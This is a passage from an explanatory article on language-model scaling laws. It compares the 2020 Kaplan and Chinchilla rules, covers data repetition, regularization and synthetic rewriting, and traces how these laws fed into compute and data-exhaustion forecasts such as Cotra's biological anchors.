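| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The added-penalty formula led to the lowest perplexity each time. Its margin in the second row is small, but repeating two of its runs changed the perplexity by no more than 0.04. In the third row, the gap between 17.73 and 20.44 is about 0.14 nats. The Chinchilla formula treats repeated text as new, and following it made the model worse when compute doubled from 1 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^19.

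Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to favor smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the starting formula, which came from DeepMind runs with different tokenization and training code. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no role. The discount on excess parameters then compensated for much of the error, which made large models look less useful than they were. Refitting the constants to the single-epoch runs raised the explained variance to 99% and nearly eliminated the discount. The same formula then implied that larger models and fewer epochs were better.

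### How regularization changes the penalty

Weight decay has a large effect on the penalty, which supports Kaplan and colleagues' caveat about their untuned dropout. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by a factor of 29. Switching to the educational web text changed P by only 5%.

Strong weight decay raised the single-epoch loss at every compute budget, so it helps only when a model repeats its data enough. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that a weight decay of 1.0 would overtake 0.1 at about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, the best recommended run with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the standard setting.

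Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute, tuning weight decay separately for each model size. With the standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

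In the 2020 formula, a larger model with early stopping always does at least slightly better. Bryant and Liu instead assumed that, for a given dataset, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond some model size. The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that both patterns can occur, depending on regularization. However, their curve is based on only four model sizes, so the limit of 3.43 is an extrapolation.

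Even that limit depends on the training method. An ensemble of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each, whose predictions were averaged, reached a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. With retuned settings, the estimated limit for a very large ensemble of such models was 3.27. In the 2020 formula, by contrast, the loss of a model of unlimited size depends only on the number of unique tokens.

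Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that when weight decay is held fixed, the law from Lovelace and colleagues predicts that more compute can eventually make the best achievable loss worse. With 100 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at around 10^18 operations and then rises. More compute should never hurt, because a developer can always leave some of it unused, so the rise reflects a training recipe that has no good way to use the extra compute.

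Baron and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, unique tokens and epochs. The best weight decay was about 2.3 times higher for a model eight times larger and about 1.6 times higher when the epochs doubled, but it fell by nearly half when the unique tokens doubled. Tuning lowered the loss, but the loss of single models still rose at the largest compute budgets. Adding ensembles removed the rise. On 100 million tokens, tuning and ensembles together reached 3.27 nats at 10^19 operations and less than 3.20 at 10^20, while the older recipe never got below 3.35.

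If dropout behaves like weight decay, Kaplan's fixed dropout rate was too low for large models on small subsets, and the 2020 experiment overstated their penalties. Better tuning would then have lowered the exponent too. In the fits above, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 likewise lowers the percentage-based exponent from 0.65 to about 0.55 in the example with 250 million parameters and 200 million tokens. Nobody has repeated the 2020 experiment with dropout tuned for each run, so it is unknown how much tuning would change the 0.74 exponent.

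### Rewriting the data instead of repeating it

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each document in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and train on the results. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, using 5 billion tokens of educational web text and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the 2020 rule of thumb calls for about 50 billion unique tokens, about ten times the size of their dataset.

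Models trained on the original text alone began to overfit after three epochs. The team then mixed in rewrites generated by a model of the same size trained on the same 5 billion tokens. At every model size, the best mixture beat the best run on the original text. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% at the smallest compute budget to 71% at the largest.

The rewriting model learned almost everything from the original corpus, but it learned the task from 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger outside model. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from extracting more from the same text. The gain was smaller on a second web corpus. These results complicate the D in N^0.74/D, because a developer's supply of useful training text no longer depends only on the number of unique human-written tokens. They do not give a new exponent, because Roberts and colleagues fitted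 their law separately for each model size.

### What theory predicts

The usual argument for the 2020 formula's 1/D assumption is that parameters trained on a finite sample miss the best possible values by a random error, typically proportional to 1/√D. Because the test loss is flat at its minimum, a small error raises it in proportion to the square of the error, or 1/D.

The repeated-data fits do not show a consistent 1/D decline in the overfitting penalty. At a fixed model size and number of epochs, the penalty in the four-constant law falls as U^(−γκ), where γκ is 0.85 for the web-text runs with standard weight decay, 1.42 with strong weight decay, and 0.42 for Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. However, the argument for 1/D applies only when the error is small, and many of these models had more parameters than unique tokens.

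In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2024) call the 1/D pattern variance-limited scaling. They contrast it with resolution-limited scaling, which appears when the model is so large that only the amount of data limits the loss, or when data is so plentiful that only model size does. In the data-limited case, more examples cover the space of possible inputs more finely, and the loss falls with a smaller exponent that depends on the structure of the data. The 2020 formula contains both patterns, with a 1/D correction for a model of fixed size and a much slower decline, close to D^(−0.1), for a model of unlimited size.

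Bahri and colleagues give the 1/D assumption a firmer basis, but 0.74 is a ratio of two resolution-limited exponents, one for model size and one for data. In a simplified model they could solve, the two exponents are equal, which would make the ratio 1.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent for real text from how much earlier text a model can learn to use. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). A dataset of D tokens has random noise of about 1/√D, which hides any weaker link, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2b)). With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−g). Substituting the longest usable distance for n gives a loss that falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

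Both b and g can be estimated without fitting the curve of loss against dataset size. The predicted exponents, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles, were consistent with the losses of models trained on those texts. The match covers only small datasets, in which the usable distance was a few tens of tokens.

This partly explains why the loss falls so slowly with data, which Kaplan and colleagues called mysterious. It cannot produce the exponent 0.74, because Cagnetta and colleagues assume a model large enough that its size does not limit the loss, so they predict no exponent for model size.

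## Forecasts built on the two laws, and the models trained since

A difference of a few tenths in the data exponent is hard to see within one experiment, but it matters much more in forecasts that span many orders of magnitude. With 10,000 times more compute, the optimal model has about 830 times more parameters and trains on 12 times more tokens under the 2020 rule, compared with 100 times more of each under Chinchilla's. The table shows what a thousandfold increase in parameters requires if training processes each token once.

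| Rule | Growth in tokens | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 compute-optimal rule, D ∝ N^0.37 | 13 times | 13,000 times |
| 2020 overfitting rule, D ∝ N^0.74 | 170 times | 170,000 times |
| Chinchilla's rule, D ∝ N | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

### The predicted breakdown point

Kaplan and colleagues based a forecast on the conflict between their two rules. If the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, data must grow as N^0.74, or C^0.54, to keep overfitting constant. But in compute-optimal runs that never repeat text, data grows only as about C^0.26.

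Kaplan et al. (2020) compared two predictions of the loss to find where the compute trend must break down. When compute C is spent optimally, the loss should fall as C^(−0.05). But the amount of data limits how low the loss can go, and with data growing as C^0.26, that limit falls only as about C^(−0.03). The predicted loss starts above the limit but falls faster, so the two eventually cross. The paper put the crossing near 10^4 PF-days (8.6 × 10^23 operations), 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token.

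Kaplan et al. warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. The two curves are nearly parallel, so small changes in the constants move the point where they cross by a lot. Repeating the calculation with the rounded constants printed in the paper gives about 10^5 PF-days and 1.5 nats.

Kaplan and colleagues gave the obvious interpretation, that the scaling laws fail at or before the crossing. They also speculated that a model at that point has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would roughly measure how unpredictable language is.

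Training runs have since far exceeded that compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* puts Google's PaLM (2022) at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or 29,000 PF-days. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites estimates of around 5 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which is nearly 60 times the predicted point and well outside the tenfold margin.

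Passing the crossing point does not refute the forecast, which assumed that data would grow only as C^0.26. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a run of GPT-4's size would use about 13 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's rule, over ten times the number at the crossing. The first interpretation turned out to be right, since the compute-optimal rule failed, and much earlier than predicted. In DeepMind's head-to-head test, the model size chosen using the rule was already the worse one at 12 PF-days.

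The second interpretation is harder to judge. Chinchilla's fitted irreducible loss, 1.69 in the original and 1.82 in the refit, is close to 1.7, but loss per token depends on the text and the tokenizer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of the irreducible loss from several studies, which range from 1.68 to 2.01. In the 2020 data a token averaged 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. A fair comparison would need the same conversion for DeepMind's text. The two numbers also measure different things. At 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.93, which is 0.12 above its irreducible loss.

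### Model sizes and token counts in practice

From 2020 to early 2022, developers used extra compute mostly to add parameters. The first five rows of the table come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the Llama 3 rows come from Villalobos and colleagues. The last two rows come from the 2025 technical reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
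|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
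| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion total, 22 billion active | 36 trillion | 150 total, 1,600 active |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion total, 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 15 total, 480 active |

The early models were close to what the 2020 compute-optimal rule recommends, but were trained on somewhat more text. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the rule recommends 120 billion tokens, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. The overfitting law implies that GPT-3's loss was at least 6% higher than it would have been with unlimited data, and MT-NLG's at least 12% higher. These minimum gaps would have remained even if the developers had repeated their text until it stopped helping. Both figures come from extrapolating the law to models over a hundred times larger than any in the 2020 experiment.

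After Chinchilla, developers adopted its ratio of training tokens to parameters and then far exceeded it. The compute-optimal split minimizes only the compute used in training. A model in use also performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as people use it.

The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters trained on about 3.65 trillion tokens would match Chinchilla's loss. Training it takes about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it takes half as much. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 125 billion tokens. At that rate, the smaller model would save more compute than its extra training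 used in under three weeks.

According to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, an influential analysis of this trade-off by Sardana and colleagues relied on the faulty original constants. The analysis's exact recommendations are therefore doubtful, but the reason for overtraining does not depend on those constants. Developers overtrain their largest models less because the extra training is more expensive. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, and Llama 3 70B on about 10 times as many.

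Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Their total parameters determine how much memory they need, and their active parameters determine the compute per token. Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to parameters is slightly below Chinchilla's 20 by its total count and 24 times Chinchilla's by its active count. The two laws come from models that use every parameter for every token, so neither specifies which count to use. Even with all its parameters counted, Kimi K2 was trained on about four times the 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens that the overfitting rule requires.

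None of these token counts is evidence for or against either law. A developer who trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens knows that a larger model would have made better use of the training compute, but has decided that running cost matters more. The early cluster around 300 billion tokens is also hard to interpret because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, it is unclear which scaling recipe many developers followed. Data quality affects how much a model learns from each token. Reported counts also often combine fresh, repeated and machine-written text, whereas the D in N^0.74/D counts only unique tokens. Alibaba, for example, used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of the tokens for Qwen3.

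### The compute saved by switching rules

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Chinchilla's compute-optimal rule saves over the 2020 rule. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was true, used it to predict the loss of a model sized by the 2020 rule, and then calculated how much compute a Chinchilla-style run would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the Chinchilla-style run would need 3.7 times less compute.

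The saving grows with scale because the 2020 rule trains models on too little data. Under that rule, tokens grow only as C^0.27. The data shortfall in the formula shrinks as D^(−0.28), so it falls as C^(−0.076). Under the best split of compute between model size and data, the shortfalls from both fall as about C^(−0.154). At large budgets, almost all the avoidable loss under the 2020 rule therefore comes from the data shortfall, and the saving grows roughly as the square root of compute.

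Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants, with β rounded to 0.28. The table gives the results of their formula at four budgets, first with these constants and then with Epoch AI's refitted ones.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving, original constants | Saving, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 10^24 | 18 times | 8 times |
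| 10^26 | 130 times | 39 times |

The correction cuts the largest saving by more than two thirds. The savings at the largest compute budgets are also hypothetical. Under the 2020 rule, a training run of 10^26 operations would use a model with 34 trillion parameters and less than half a trillion tokens, and no developer is known to have built anything like it. For models that companies did build, the refitted formula implies smaller savings. A better split of compute between parameters and tokens could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of its compute, Gopher with half and MT-NLG with a third.

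Scale matters for forecasts of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods improved compute efficiency 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that most of this gain came from changes that help more at larger scale, including the switch to Chinchilla's rule. A forecaster who treats such gains as a steady annual rate would overestimate them for small budgets, and could wrongly expect them to continue if compute stopped growing.

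### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast to use a data exponent is Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford it. For the approaches based on neural networks, the formula was

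training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points. Cotra based F on the human brain and arrived at a central estimate of about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

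Cotra set α at about 0.8, relying heavily on the 2020 scaling paper. This value is close to the paper's overfitting exponent, which is 0.74 or 0.80 depending on the fit, and about twice its compute-optimal exponent. The exponent affected most of the forecast. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three neural network anchors and 10% to a genome anchor that uses the same scaling law.

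Chinchilla implied an α of 1. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a link post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than the models of the time would therefore need 10 times more compute than the report had estimated. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one trusted the neural network anchors. According to a reply in the same discussion, the report's range for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 or more.

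Other readers found it strange that Chinchilla pushed the forecast back, since it had shown how to get a better model from the same compute. The forecast moved back because Cotra fixed the number of parameters by analogy with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. If one instead fixes the loss that a transformative model must reach, a better training rule brings the date forward. Commenters also argued that the brain may be large for the amount of data it gets, since a person cannot read the whole internet. A model with more data might then match it with fewer parameters. This objection seems right, and it means that a correction to the scaling law can make the forecast earlier or later.

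*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) changed the exponent α from 0.8 to 1, but other changes had a larger effect. Cotra now thought that automating AI research would be enough to set off transformative change, which required a less capable model. The estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040. The horizon length had always been a greater source of uncertainty than α. Varying it across its plausible range moved the median training compute from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, so a tenfold correction is small by comparison.

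*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a later post on reinforcement learning experiments, gave the framework some support by finding that compute requirements still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent. The forecast date has held up less well, though the data exponent was not the main problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a timeline centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and points to underestimated growth in effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms.

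### When text runs out

The exponent matters more for forecasts of how much data a model will need. Under the 2020 overfitting rule, a model with Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 260 trillion unique tokens, compared with 6,000 trillion under Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens.

The blogger nostalgebraist's 2022 post "chinchilla's wild implications" brought to a wide audience the concern that developers might be running out of data. Epoch AI notes that the post used Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants to illustrate this. The refit weakens that case but doesn't overturn it. With the constants as DeepMind printed them, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. With the refitted constants, its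 loss would be 1.949, better than Chinchilla's 1.974. Gopher's excess loss due to limited data drops from 0.25 to 0.13 nats, which is still more than twice its excess loss due to limited size.

A comment on Cotra's update cites nostalgebraist's estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available for training. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on almost five times as many, so the estimate was far below what developers could collect.

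Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, built a fuller forecast. The 2022 version expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The 2024 revision proceeds in three steps:

- **Supply.** They estimated the number of pages in Google's index at 250 billion and multiplied it by the average amount of text per page. They then kept the 10% to 40% that seemed good enough for training and allowed for repetition, which they assumed could multiply the value of the text by up to five. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.
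- **Demand.** They averaged two projections. One extended the historical growth of training datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The other started from projected compute and applied Chinchilla's ratio, which makes tokens grow as the square root of compute.
- **Crossing.** Demand reaches supply between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, in a run of about 5 × 10^28 operations. If developers train on five times the Chinchilla ratio, it happens about a year earlier.

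The dates are less uncertain than the inputs because demand for data grows exponentially. The estimate for the indexed web ranges from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, a factor of 16, but demand growing 2.4 times a year increases by that factor in only about three years. For the same reason, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding private messages and closed social networks would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

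The forecast depends heavily on Chinchilla being right. Under the 2020 compute-optimal rule, a run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need fewer than 3 trillion tokens, and text would not run short for decades. Chinchilla's split for the same budget is about 20 trillion parameters and 400 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the overfitting rule, 5,000 × N^0.74, gives 35 trillion unique tokens. Reaching 400 trillion would then take about 11 passes over the same text, and the repeated-data experiments suggest that so many passes are worth much less than fresh text unless developers also change the training method.

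Published datasets have so far kept pace with the projected demand. The historical trend rises from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 24 trillion in 2025, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 that year. Other models generated trillions of those tokens, so the total overstates how much human text Alibaba used. Villalobos and colleagues had called synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage and expected developers to keep scaling after public human text ran out.
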